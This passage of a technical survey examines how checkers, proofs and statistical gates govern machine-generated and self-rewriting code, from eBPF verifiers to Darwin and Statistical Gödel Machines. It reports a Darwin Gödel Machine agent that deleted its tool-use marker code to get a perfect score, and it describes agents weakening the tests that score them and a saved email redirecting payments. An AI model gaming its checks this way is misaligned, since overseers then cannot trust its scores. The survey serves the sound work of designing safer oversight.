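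Jia and colleagues looked only for false rejections, so these cases show how much work a false rejection can cause but not how often one happens. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reproduced 235 rejections from forum questions, project histories and the kernel's own tests. The program was wrong in 191 of them, but the source code was correct in the other 44, or 19%. The compiler caused 18 of these 44 rejections, the machine's configuration 14 and the verifier itself 12. The kernel's tests include programs that are supposed to fail, so the share of false rejections in everyday development may differ.

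The reason for a rejection is often hard to find. In 47% of the cases, the only error code was EINVAL, which means "invalid argument" and fits almost any mistake. The verifier also writes a log, but the last line shows the instruction where checking stopped, and the mistake may be much earlier. The most common message had nine causes.

### How many model-written programs pass

Before Vulcan, the same group built PolicySmith, an evolutionary search in which a language model writes rules for computer systems. *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) first applied it to web caches, where 92% of the candidates compiled on the first attempt. The paper then applied it to congestion control, in which a rule decides how much data a network connection may have in transit. These candidates had to pass the eBPF verifier. Of 100 candidates, 63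 passed on the first attempt and another 19 passed after the model received the error output.

The most common mistakes were using floating-point arithmetic, which kernel code may not use, and dividing without checking for zero, so most of the rejections were probably correct. The accepted rules varied widely in quality, using between 23% and 98% of the capacity of a simulated network link.

Clearer error messages could help repair more rejected candidates. Zheng and colleagues wrote bpfix, a tool that reads the verifier's log and finds where the verifier could no longer prove a fact it needed to accept the program. For example, a register may hold a valid address until the compiler's code turns it into an ordinary number. They gave language models 75 broken programs to repair, with either the original log or the tool's explanation.

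| Programs repaired, out of 75 | Original log | bpfix explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B, one attempt | 22 | 38 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with one retry | 30 | 44 |
| GLM 5.2, one attempt | 28 | 38 |
| GLM 5.2, with one retry | 47 | 52 |

GLM 5.2 benefited more from a second attempt with the original log than from a better explanation on the first attempt. A search that allows retries may therefore gain less from bpfix than the one-attempt results suggest. The test did not include the strongest commercial models, which may need less help.

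Feedback from a checker also helped in a search for programs that construct numerical approximations to derivatives. In *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), 55% of the candidates passed when the model received the checker's full measurements, compared with 26.7% when it received feedback on structure alone and 13.3% with random search.

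### How rejection steers a search

A rejected candidate usually has no descendants, so the checker influences what the search explores. Suppose a search starts with equal numbers of simple and complex programs, and the checker accepts 80% of the simple ones and 10% of the complex ones. Simple programs then outnumber complex ones eight to one among the survivors. If every survivor has the same number of offspring, and offspring resemble their parents, the ratio is 512 to 1 after three rounds. To keep their share, complex programs would need to score well enough to have eight times as many offspring each. Storing programs on separate islands doesn't help, because every island uses the same checker.

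The search may also settle on a worse design that is easier to check. In the buffer example, a mutation could limit each record to 400 bytes. The offset and length would each be at most 400, so the verifier would calculate an end of at most 800 and accept the program. But this version would cut a 500-byte record short even if the second record needed only 100 bytes. The search would have no accepted program that shares the space properly, and the scores would not show that one was possible.

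The best evidence of this effect comes from fuzzers, programs that look for bugs by mutating inputs and keeping those that reach new code. *BRF* (2023) reports that in 48-hour sessions with the fuzzer Syzkaller, only 19.5% of attempts to load an eBPF program passed the verifier, and the programs that passed were simple. In *eBPF Security in the Wild* (2026), Chen, Ming and colleagues ran Syzkaller for 72 hours on an older kernel and found that it reached many parts of the eBPF code but explored only a narrow range of behaviour. This evidence is indirect, because fuzzers don't select programs for how well they do a job, and a language model writes more sensible code than random mutation does.

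A designer can test whether the checker is holding the search back by scoring a sample of rejected candidates in an isolated simulator that blocks forbidden memory accesses. If the rejected programs often beat the accepted ones without breaking a rule, the designer could let the search keep some of them as parents, as K2 does, or try to prove that the best of them are safe.

### Letting someone else find the proof

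In a 1997 paper, George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*. The computer that will run a program (the host) publishes its safety rules, and whoever supplies the program attaches a proof that it follows them. The host determines from the program's text exactly what must be proved, so a supplier can't substitute a proof about some other program.

Cai and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to use this idea for eBPF that ended after the proofs turned out to be very large. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, proposed a change to the kernel that asks for a proof only when the ordinary verifier fails:

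1. The verifier finds the instructions that affect the failed check.
2. It writes a formula stating that a run takes this path and breaks the rule.
3. A solver outside the kernel tries to prove that the formula can never be true.
4. A small checker inside the kernel examines the proof. If every step is valid, the verifier continues.

For the buffer, let *u* be the number of bytes already used. In the formula, *u* is between 0 and 800, and *u* + (800 − *u*) > 800. Canceling *u* leaves 800 > 800, a contradiction. The full proof takes up 852 bytes and has 33 steps, 20 of which only deal with conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers.

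The kernel doesn't have to trust such solvers, which have more than 500,000 lines of code, while the checker has about 5,000. With the checker, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. Even the largest proofs, at around 8 megabytes, took no more than about three seconds to check.

This division of work suits an evolutionary system because the outer loop can spend any amount of time looking for proofs for its best candidates, on its own machines, without adding to the code that the kernel has to trust. In a related design that Cai and colleagues describe, the compiler produces the proofs in advance and stores them in the program's file.

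### Thirteen bugs in the checker

The safety of this design depends on the 5,000 lines in the kernel. Sun reported that automated tools had found no memory errors in that code. When Cai and colleagues set out to build a proved version of the checker, they found 13 bugs. One left some proof steps unchecked, six were rules that gave wrong results, four were missing checks on a rule's inputs, and two were memory errors. They confirmed on a running kernel that some of the bugs let unsafe programs through.

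The unchecked steps made up 7.2% of all steps in the proofs for one set of test programs, and even the proof for the 800-byte buffer contains one. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose this bug, because a working solver writes correct steps, and a checker that skips a correct step still gives the right result.

One of the faulty rules, about comparing two products, is correct for ordinary whole numbers but can fail on a computer, where numbers have a fixed size and can wrap around. In signed 8-bit arithmetic, for instance, 64 × 2 gives −128. Cai and colleagues discovered the error when they tried and failed to prove the rule.

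Their replacement, Keel, has two layers. One is a checker written in Lean and proved to accept only valid proofs, and the other is about 6,600 lines of C that can run in the kernel. Another proof shows that the C version accepts nothing the Lean version would reject, never misuses or leaks memory, and runs in at most linear time in the size of its input. The proof of the time bound uses an amortised argument like the one for growing arrays.

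Kernels with the old checker and with Keel accepted the same 1,226 of the 1,588 program files in the main test. Keel rejected the invalid proofs that the old checker had accepted, and it was 1.3 times as fast overall. Both checkers took 12 to 13 microseconds on 98.6% of the proofs, but Keel was twice as fast on the rest. Keel stores each expression only once, so it can check whether two expressions are the same by comparing two numbers, but it typically uses slightly more memory.

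The two proofs about the C code run to about 65,000 lines, or ten for every line of C. Cai and colleagues developed them with help from Claude Code and a Gemini 4 model. They don't have to trust either tool, because Lean checks every proof.

### What remains in the trusted base

Keel removes the proof rules and the checker's own code from the trusted base. The guarantee still depends on:

- the eBPF verifier, which writes the formula;
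- the definitions, in Lean, of fixed-size arithmetic and of the part of C that Keel uses;
- assumptions about seven kernel functions that Keel calls;
- a 268-line program that prints the C code;
- the C compiler;
- Lean itself.

The verifier is the most worrying item because, if it writes the wrong formula, a proof of that formula establishes nothing about the program. *SafeBPF* (2024) notes that the verifier had more than doubled in size in four years, that it had no formal specification, and that researchers had proved only parts of it correct. Those parts include the range calculations, which a tool called Agni now checks in the verifier's regular testing.

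Chen and colleagues collected 2,766 eBPF vulnerabilities, mostly from bug fixes in the kernel, and traced 520 of them to the verifier. Another 222 were in the compiler that turns an approved program into machine code. A compiler bug can make the machine do something the verifier did not approve.

*Unleashing Unprivileged eBPF Potential with Dynamic Sandboxing* (2023) divides the eBPF verifier's faults into implementation bugs, where the code applies a rule wrongly, and specification bugs, where a necessary rule is missing. Because of both kinds, the Linux community has largely given up on letting ordinary users load eBPF programs. According to Jia and colleagues, the verifier now serves to catch honest mistakes by trusted administrators, not to stop attackers.

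An evolutionary search is more likely than an honest programmer to get an unsafe program past such a checker. If one candidate in 100,000 triggers a bug in the checker, a run of a million candidates will contain about ten that do. If breaking the rule also makes a program faster, as skipping a safety test might, selection will favour those ten. A designer should therefore treat the candidates as if an attacker had written them.

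### Choosing and auditing a checker

A checker is easiest to trust when it has few properties to check. A function that only scores items can be written in a language without pointers, such as Anvil, so the checker doesn't need to determine which memory addresses a write could reach. The complexity of a verifier like eBPF's is justified only if the evolved code has to handle memory itself.

Another option is to do some checks at runtime. In Rex, a system by Jia and colleagues, developers write kernel programs in a safe subset of Rust. The compiler enforces most of the rules, and runtime checks stop a program that uses too much stack or takes too long. A runtime bounds check on each write would let the buffer program through, because its writes never go past byte 800. The drawbacks are that the Rust compiler becomes part of the trusted base and that a faulty program may stop halfway through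 its work.

To measure false rejections, a designer can collect programs that experts consider safe, written in several styles, and count how many the checker rejects. The collection should include long programs and programs that depend on a relationship between two values, because the eBPF verifier tends to reject both kinds. For each rejection, the checker should give a message that a language model can act on. The designer can test these messages by counting how many rejected programs the model repairs.

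Finding false acceptances takes more effort. The designer needs at least one faulty program to test each rule. If the checker takes proofs as input, the designer also needs damaged proofs, because correct ones don't reveal which steps the checker fails to check. Running two independently written checkers on the same inputs also helps, since any disagreement means that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete. Cai and colleagues did this with 64 million altered proofs.

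Even when a checker has a proof, someone still needs to examine what the proof covers. Agni had proved that the verifier handled branches soundly, but only for values that could occur. An impossible path has no such values, so the theorem was true whatever the verifier did there, and it did not rule out the contradictory ranges that led to false rejections.

The audit also has to be repeated when the checker changes. Cilium's developers have had to write programs that avoid different verifier bugs in different kernel versions. Before upgrading, an operator can load every deployed program on a spare machine running the new kernel, and keep a simple fallback program that both the old and new kernels accept.

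## Checking a system that rewrites itself

A bad cache rule that a faulty checker accepts does damage only while it runs. Some systems also let the search edit the agent that writes the next edits, so one bad edit to the agent can make every later edit worse. If the agent can access the code that checks or scores it, one edit can weaken the test that every later version must pass. Small losses can also add up over many versions, even if each is too small to notice.

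### Proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes the strictest check, in which a program may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about its surroundings, and the utility it should maximise. A later essay, *2006* (2007), outlines the search, in which the machine generates pairs of proofs and programs until a proof establishes that switching to the paired program will raise the utility. The new program may replace anything, including the part that searches for proofs.

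The proof must show that the new code is better than the old and that switching now is better than waiting, because the machine could keep searching and find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and its utility function.

Such proofs are rarely available. Suppose an agent is about to add "run the tests before you answer" to its own prompt. Nobody has the axioms needed to prove that this helps. They would have to imply how a language model with billions of parameters will react to the new sentence on tasks that users have not sent yet.

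Even with better axioms, no gate that always reaches a decision can be both sound and complete for improvement, as with other properties of a program's behaviour. Moser, Frolov and colleagues show this in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) with an update that contains a copy of the gate, runs it on itself, and is an improvement only if the gate rejects it. A gate that requires a proof is sound if its proof system is, but they show that it misses infinitely many improvements.

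A time limit blocks this particular trick. If the gate runs each candidate for up to a minute, a candidate that contains the whole gate needs more than a minute and fails.

### Benchmark scores instead of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and co-authors replaced the proof with a test. Their system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it selects some as parents, has each parent edit its own code, and tests the resulting child on programming tasks. Children that can still edit code join the archive, and the system discards the rest. On SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from software projects, the best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%. The agents ran in a sandbox under human supervision and could not edit the code that maintains the archive and selects parents.

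These precautions did not prevent cheating. In one experiment, the agents were supposed to stop pretending that they had used a tool. The scoring function looked for special markers of tool use in the agent's log. One descendant deleted the code that wrote the markers and got a perfect score. It did not change the scoring function, but the function relied on markers written by code the agent could edit.

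A high score is also a poor guide to which agent will have the best descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) instead selects parents by the pooled test results of each agent and its descendants. Suppose agent A passed 6 of its 10 tests and its descendants passed 8 of 20, while agent B passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 13 of 20. A has the better score, but B is more likely to become the next parent because its pooled result is 17 of 30, compared with 14 of 30 for A. On a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, this measure had a correlation of 0.78 with the best result among an agent's later descendants, compared with 0.29 for the measure that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses.

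The better guide used less than half the processor time. Starting from an agent that solved 24 of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine found one that solved 34 in 517 hours of processor time. The Darwin Gödel Machine took 1,231 hours to find one that solved 32. The difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. In a larger run on 500 tasks, the success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks that the search had not used, it rose from 34.8% to 40.1%. The smaller gain may mean some of the improvement was specific to the benchmark.

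Wang and colleagues prove that a perfect version of their measure would be enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions, if proofs use no resources, tests are repeatable and only the final agent matters. In practice, they estimate the measure from a limited number of test runs, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any particular edit. Their stated precaution is a full sandbox, which limits what an agent can do during the search but provides no evidence about how the final agent will behave outside the sandbox.

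A program's score can also rise over several generations, without any cheating, while the number of tasks it can solve falls. Moser and colleagues construct an example in which a benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit. The first version of the program can solve all ten tasks but is too slow, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, it scores 5 but can solve only five tasks, even with unlimited time. A gate that compares scores would accept every update. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a much larger time limit, which would reveal the loss.

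### A compiler that compiles itself

For some properties, one proof can cover every later version. A compiler is correct if the machine code it produces always behaves like the program it was given. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (2026), Adam Chlipala explains how such a guarantee carries over when the compiler compiles itself:

1. Prove that the compiler's source code is correct, which means that for every program P, its output behaves like P.
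2. Compile the compiler with itself. The theorem covers every program, including this one, so the compiled version behaves like the source code and is therefore correct too.
3. Use the compiled version to compile the compiler again. The theorem applies again, and so on for any number of rounds.

This is a proof by induction. The compiler's behavior stays the same in every round, while its speed or memory use may improve. But with an ordinary compiler, the second round only reproduces the first round's output, because both apply the same rules to the same text. Chlipala proposes a verified compiler that searches a large space of alternative programs in parallel. Such a compiler could keep improving, because a faster version can examine more alternatives in the same time.

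Few verified compilers can compile themselves. The best-known one, CompCert, cannot, because it compiles C but is written in the language of the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq). CakeML, which compiles a dialect of the language ML, can compile itself.

The proof has to cover the machine code, because a proof about the source code alone would miss a backdoor that the compiler adds. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to one particular program and adds this same behaviour to every new compiler it compiles. The attacker can then restore the compiler's original source code, and the backdoor survives although no source code contains it.

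The induction also needs a fixed specification. Suppose a gate for numerical software lets each version's results differ from the previous version's by up to 0.1%. A hundred versions could all pass, and the last one could be off by more than 10%. Comparing every version with the original specification prevents this drift. If someone rewrites the compiler's source code to add a new optimisation, the new code needs its own proof against the original specification. The guarantee covers only what is in the specification, and an ordinary compiler's specification does not cover timing leaks.

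### The Löbian obstacle

The compiler theorem is about what programs do. It is harder for a system to trust its successor's reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which then do the same, like tiles in a repeating pattern.

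Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. A considers handing over to B, a faster agent with the same axioms and the same rule. It seems that A should approve, but the proof fails:

1. A cannot check all of B's future actions in advance, because B will face situations that A can't foresee.
2. A does know that B will act only after proving from T that the action is safe.
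3. To conclude that B's actions are safe, A also needs to prove from T that whatever T proves to be safe really is safe.
4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only for statements S that T can already prove.
5. A can therefore trust B only about actions that A could have proved safe without B.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this inability to form trust the Löbian obstacle.

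The proof of Löb's theorem uses self-reference, as the halting proof does. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S", and let L be a statement equivalent to "if T proves L, then S". If T proved L, it would also prove "T proves L", and therefore S. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves "if T proves L, then T proves S". Combined with the assumption, this gives "if T proves L, then S". That statement is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore S. If T proved "if T proves S, then S" for every S, S could be "0 = 1", and T would be inconsistent.

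One approach is to give B weaker axioms than A's, so that A can prove them reliable. B's successor then needs even weaker axioms, so a system that starts with ten levels of strength can rewrite itself only ten times.

Another response to the obstacle is to give up certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility do preserve them. This theory concerns idealised agents, and a designer can't yet use it to build a gate.

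### Keeping the checker outside

For most engineering purposes, a designer can avoid much of the problem by keeping the property and the checker fixed. Every version must supply a proof of the same property, such as "this program halts and names an item in the cache", and an outside program checks it. Because each proof is checked, no version has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound. People have to trust the checker's axioms, but only once, and the system never has to prove that those axioms are reliable.

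The obstacle returns if the system tries to replace the checker with one that uses stronger axioms. Replacing it with a faster checker that uses the same axioms avoids the obstacle. The system then has to prove only that the new checker accepts nothing the old one would reject, which is a statement about two programs. The previous section described a proof of this kind about Keel's C code.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, built a self-rewriting system around a fixed checker. Their agents prove mathematical statements in Lean. An agent may rewrite its prompts, its tools, its way of working, and even the code that decides how to make further edits. Lean, the scoring and the management of practice problems stay in a separate runtime that the agents can't edit. Several safeguards protect this division:

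- The runtime ignores what the agent reports and checks each proof again, against its own copy of the problem.
- It rejects any proof that contains new top-level commands, which could swap the theorem for an easier one.
- It also rejects "sorry" and "admit", which Lean accepts as placeholders for missing steps.
- The agent's code runs in separate processes on a copy of the workspace, and the runtime undoes or rejects any change to protected files.

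The deletion that defeated the Darwin Gödel Machine's scoring function would not work here, because the proof is the only thing the runtime needs from the agent.

The first agent made a single attempt at each problem and solved 31 of 244 test problems (12.7%). After 15 generations, the best agent solved 110 (45.1%). Harder practice problems replaced easy ones as the agents improved, under rules that the agents could not change. In a second run with a fixed set of practice problems, the best agent solved 78 (32.0%). Li and colleagues tested more agents from the first run, which gave that run more chances at a high result, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 32 problems.

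The checker prevents an unproved theorem from counting as solved, however the agent rewrites itself. It does not guarantee that each version is better than the last, and results on the test problems did not improve steadily.

### An error budget for the whole run

Evidence that an edit improves an agent usually comes from noisy scores. Even if a single test has only a 5% error rate, a run with many tests is likely to include an error. Suppose a run proposes 100 harmful edits, and the test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each one. The chance that it rejects them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the chance that it accepts at least one is about 99.4%.

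Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test and limit the chance of error over the whole run. Their original schedule allows edit *k* an error probability of 0.05 × 6/(π²*k*²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, these probabilities add up to at most 5% however long the run lasts. The chance of wrongly accepting even one edit is therefore at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

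Later edits need more evidence because their allowance is smaller. Suppose each trial gives a score between 0 and 1, and the current version's average is already known. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a candidate no better than the current version leads by at least *m* after *n* trials is at most e^(−2*nm*²). Setting this bound equal to the allowance α gives *n* = ln(1/α)/(2*m*²). The table uses a lead of 0.02, which is two percentage points if each trial is a success or a failure.

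| | Edit 1 | Edit 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed chance of wrongful acceptance | 3.0% | 0.0003% |
| Trials needed to accept a measured lead of 0.02 | 4,400 | 15,900 |
| Trials that give a true lead of 0.02 a 90% chance of acceptance | 14,300 | 32,300 |
| Trials needed to accept a measured lead of 0.02 when the gate tests both versions on the same tasks | 17,500 | 63,500 |

The allowance shrinks by a factor of 10,000 between the two columns, but the number of trials rises less than fourfold because it depends on the logarithm of the allowance. The third row is higher than the second because a candidate with a true lead of 0.02 will show a smaller measured lead about half the time. The last row is four times the second because the difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1.

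The guarantee holds only if the candidate is final before its test begins and the test uses fresh random samples. A failed test still uses up its share of the budget, so restarting the program must not reset the count. The candidate must also be unable to change the scoring code, the test data or the record of the budget.

Wu and colleagues used a gate to accept or reject edits to an image classifier, based on a test that counts only the images on which the old and edited versions disagree. In 25,000 random draws, the first edit was right and the old version wrong 3,941 times, and the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted the edit. The second edit had scored 0.43 percentage points higher on the images used for development, but in the confirmation test the disagreements split 401 to 405, so the gate kept the old version.

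Their simulations offer less support for setting an error budget over the whole run. In one set of 2,000 runs, a quick screen with no confirmation test accepted at least one edit that was no improvement in 76.5% of runs. The full method accepted no such edits and reached a slightly better final result, but needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary 5% test on each edit also accepted no such edits, and it needed fewer comparisons than the full method. In other simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with errors from between 3% and 4% to about 0.2%. But nearly all the errors it prevented were edits that had no effect, and it also rejected a greater number of useful edits.

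### Looking at the results early

An ordinary test also requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance. Someone who checks after every trial and stops at the first favourable result will make errors more often than the stated rate. *Anytime-valid* tests allow this kind of checking. In one such test, the gate starts with one unit of play money and bets a fifth of what it has on the candidate in each comparison. The money grows by 20% if the candidate wins and shrinks by 20% if it loses. When the candidate is no better than the current version, the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

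Under the schedule above, one unit has to grow to 33 for edit 1 and to about 329,000 for edit 100. A candidate that wins 70% of its comparisons would typically need about 60 comparisons for edit 1 and 210 for edit 100. Large improvements therefore take far fewer comparisons to confirm than the leads of 0.02 in the table.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) designed a larger system around such tests. The language model stays frozen, and the agent may change only a small set of strategy instructions and the surrounding code. The system records each decision so that people can audit it later. If the evidence for an edit is too weak, the system keeps the current version, possibly indefinitely.

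Each test comes with a published guarantee, but Sengupta states that the safety of the combined system is unproved. The agent chooses its edits in response to earlier test results, and each accepted edit changes the data that later tests use. In single runs, the full set of mechanisms raised the number of programming tasks solved, out of 52, from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These runs left out the gate on edits to the surrounding code because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about it.

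### How strict the gate should be

A gate designed to make no errors over a whole run may accept no edits. With 200 test examples and the paired Hoeffding bound from the table's last row, even the first edit would need a lead of about 19 percentage points. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) ran two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine's gate with validation sets of this size. One never accepted an edit, and the other accepted three across all its runs.

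The TRUST gate limits the expected share of bad edits among those it accepts. It was tested against a greedy gate, which accepts any edit that scores higher, on three benchmarks with two language models, over 30 rounds each. On average, 45.59% of the edits that the greedy gate accepted were not improvements, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The largest drop in performance during a run averaged 5.0 percentage points with the greedy gate and 0.05 with TRUST.

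The final results were much closer. TRUST improved the agents by 24.8 points on average, the greedy gate by about 23.6, and a gate that tests each edit separately by about 22.4. The greedy gate may be good enough when a temporary drop does no damage. The case for TRUST is stronger when the agent is in use while it evolves, because users then experience every drop.

TRUST's guarantee is also much weaker than its results. In these experiments, the guarantee allowed up to 30% of accepted edits to be bad, and an edit counted as bad only if it lowered performance by at least 10 points. Five accepted edits that each lowered performance by 9 points would not violate it.

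*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the tasks that the current agent fails from those it already handles. Suppose the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and an edit improves results on those by 30 points, which adds 6 points to the overall average. If results on the other 80% may change by up to 5 points, the edit could lower the average by at most 4 points there, leaving a net gain of at least 2. If the agent fails only 5% of its tasks, the same edit adds 1.5 points and could lose 4.75, so the gate has to refuse it. Better agents therefore need stronger evidence that an edit preserves working behaviour, and at some level of performance the gate can't confirm any further improvement even if one exists. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses, instead of assuming the largest permitted change, raises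 that level.

### Edits that can be undone

Some agents edit themselves while they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools. Running thousands of trials before each edit is impractical for such agents, so it matters more that someone can reverse a bad edit later.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) requires each edit to be reversible before adopting it. Suppose an edit raises a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. To undo it, the system must have recorded the 30. If there was no time limit before the edit, the undo step must delete the setting rather than set it to 30. EvoUndo therefore tests each edit and its undo step from many starting states. It adopts the edit only if the undo step restores at least 19 of 20 familiar hidden states and 19 of 20 unfamiliar ones.

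Language models often fail to provide a working undo step for their edits. On 600 tasks, a model wrote 478 edits that worked as intended, but 197 of these had no working undo step. Asking the model to try again in the usual way repaired none of them, mainly because the available undo commands covered only simple settings and could express a correct undo step for just 48 of the 197. When told exactly which values were still wrong, the model repaired 38 of those 48. Adding commands for files, ordered lists and network connections allowed it to repair 142 of another 143 edits.

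An undo step of this kind restores the agent's own settings, files and connections, but it can't recall an email the agent sent in the meantime.

### Checking the step from one version to the next

An edit can be dangerous even when the old version and the new material both look harmless. Suppose an agent reads an email stating that a supplier has a new bank account, and saves this as a note. The note accurately records the email. A later edit saves time by letting the payment tool take account numbers from saved notes. An unverified email can now redirect money, even though the note hasn't changed.

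Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, argue from a review of 683 papers that designers should check such transitions as well as the versions before and after them. The gate would check what each piece of stored information affected by an edit could influence before and after that edit. A good score can't replace this check, because it shows only that the edit was useful on the tests, not that the information deserves more authority. In the example, the gate could require someone to confirm an account number before the payment tool may use it.

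Reversing an edit also becomes harder once later versions have built on it. If version 12 saves a faulty rule, version 15 may copy the rule into a workflow, and version 18 may write a new tool based on that workflow. Deleting the rule from version 12's memory leaves the workflow and the tool unchanged. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how to repair these inherited faults, or on whether they return once the agent starts changing itself again. At a minimum, the outer loop should record which earlier notes, rules and code each edit drew on, so that an operator who finds a fault can trace the versions that inherited it.

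## What a passed check leaves open

A passed check establishes one stated property under stated assumptions. The program can still do damage in a way the property doesn't cover, or because an assumption is false. Both risks would remain even with a perfect checker, and real checkers also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that Lean would accept a bogus proof of the theorem before a recent fix.

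### Properties that nobody wrote down

The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier does not check whether a program does its intended job or whether the data it reports contains secrets. *HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) describes nine classes of bug in programs that the verifier accepts. Some involve faults in the verifier itself, but the five classes found in real programs concern rules the verifier is not designed to enforce.

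One of these programs, filetop, reports which files are in use. It copies 4,096 bytes from the start of each file's name and passes them out of the kernel. Most names are much shorter, so the copy also includes whatever follows the name in the kernel's memory. The extra bytes included memory addresses that Linux randomises to make attacks harder. The verifier correctly confirmed that the destination had room for 4,096 bytes, but nothing in the compiled program shows how long the name is.

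Another program, BMC, handles network traffic at two points in the kernel. For incoming packets, the return value 2 means "pass", but for outgoing packets it means "drop". BMC returned 2 for outgoing packets that should have passed. The verifier did not catch this error because it accepts any whole number as the return value for outgoing packets.

Heimdall has a language model translate each program from C to Rust and then tries to prove the two versions behave identically. It succeeded for 109 of 115 programs. A failed proof can mean the translation is wrong or the original has a bug that the Rust version lacks. Dasu and colleagues found nine real bugs this way, and developers have since fixed eight.

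A strict equivalence check would have preserved these bugs. If filetop is the trusted program, an evolved replacement has to leak the same memory to pass. Heimdall avoids part of this problem by proving equivalence only for runs in which every kernel function succeeds and unset memory contains zeros. The Rust version can then handle the other runs more safely than the original did.

As a remedy, Dasu and colleagues propose a list of obligations for every program of a given type, so nobody has to specify what each program should compute. An eBPF program must set every byte it publishes, check whether a kernel function failed before using its result, and return only codes that are valid at the point in the kernel where it runs. The Rust compiler and a set of rules about the program's text enforce these obligations on the source code, which keeps distinctions that compilation removes, such as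 where one field ends and the next begins. The kernel's verifier then checks the compiled program as before.

A specification can also cover too few situations. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. Developers already use small test programs, called fuzz harnesses, to feed random data to their libraries. In OSS-Verify, an AI agent proves that a harness never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. The project covered 239 harnesses from 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. But a harness typically calls its library in one fixed order, so the proof does not cover other orders.

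Lim and colleagues give an example of a bug that a passed check can miss. A library reads data from a stream, and the harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The library wrongly limits each read to the total size of the stream instead of the amount left. If the stream holds 64 bytes, a first read of 40 bytes is harmless, but a second read of 40 starts at byte 40 and ends at byte 80, 16 bytes past the end of the stream. The proof is valid for every input because the harness never reads twice.

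The researchers propose harnesses that turn their input into any sequence of calls that a library's rules allow, so that a proof covers every program that follows those rules. Such proofs are harder, and the researchers have released harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. The broader coverage seems especially important for evolved code, since nothing in an evolutionary search makes the code call a library in the order its developers expected.

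Automated tools can find some omissions in a specification by making small random changes to a program that has passed verification. If a changed version fails the ordinary tests but the verifier still accepts it, the specification has a gap. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes AI agents building verified checkers, mentions this method. It also reports that independent reviewers who had to produce concrete counterexamples found defects that the agents' own tests had missed, including some in the published standards that the specifications followed.

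### Assumptions about the world outside the program

A proof about a program that uses a network needs a model of the network. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each system had a computer-checked proof. The study found 16 bugs, of which eleven were in the thin layer of code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in the specifications. It found none in the proved protocols after more than eight months of searching, although such protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

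One server relied on a single network read returning a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Another system relied on the network never delivering a message twice, so a duplicate message could overwrite a newer update with an old one.

A more recent case follows the same pattern. Ten AI agents wrote a file-compression library in Lean and proved, among other things, that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a 2026 blog post, describes 105 million runs of the library on random and malformed files. The runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but they crashed the part that reads archive headers, which had no proofs, and exposed an error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

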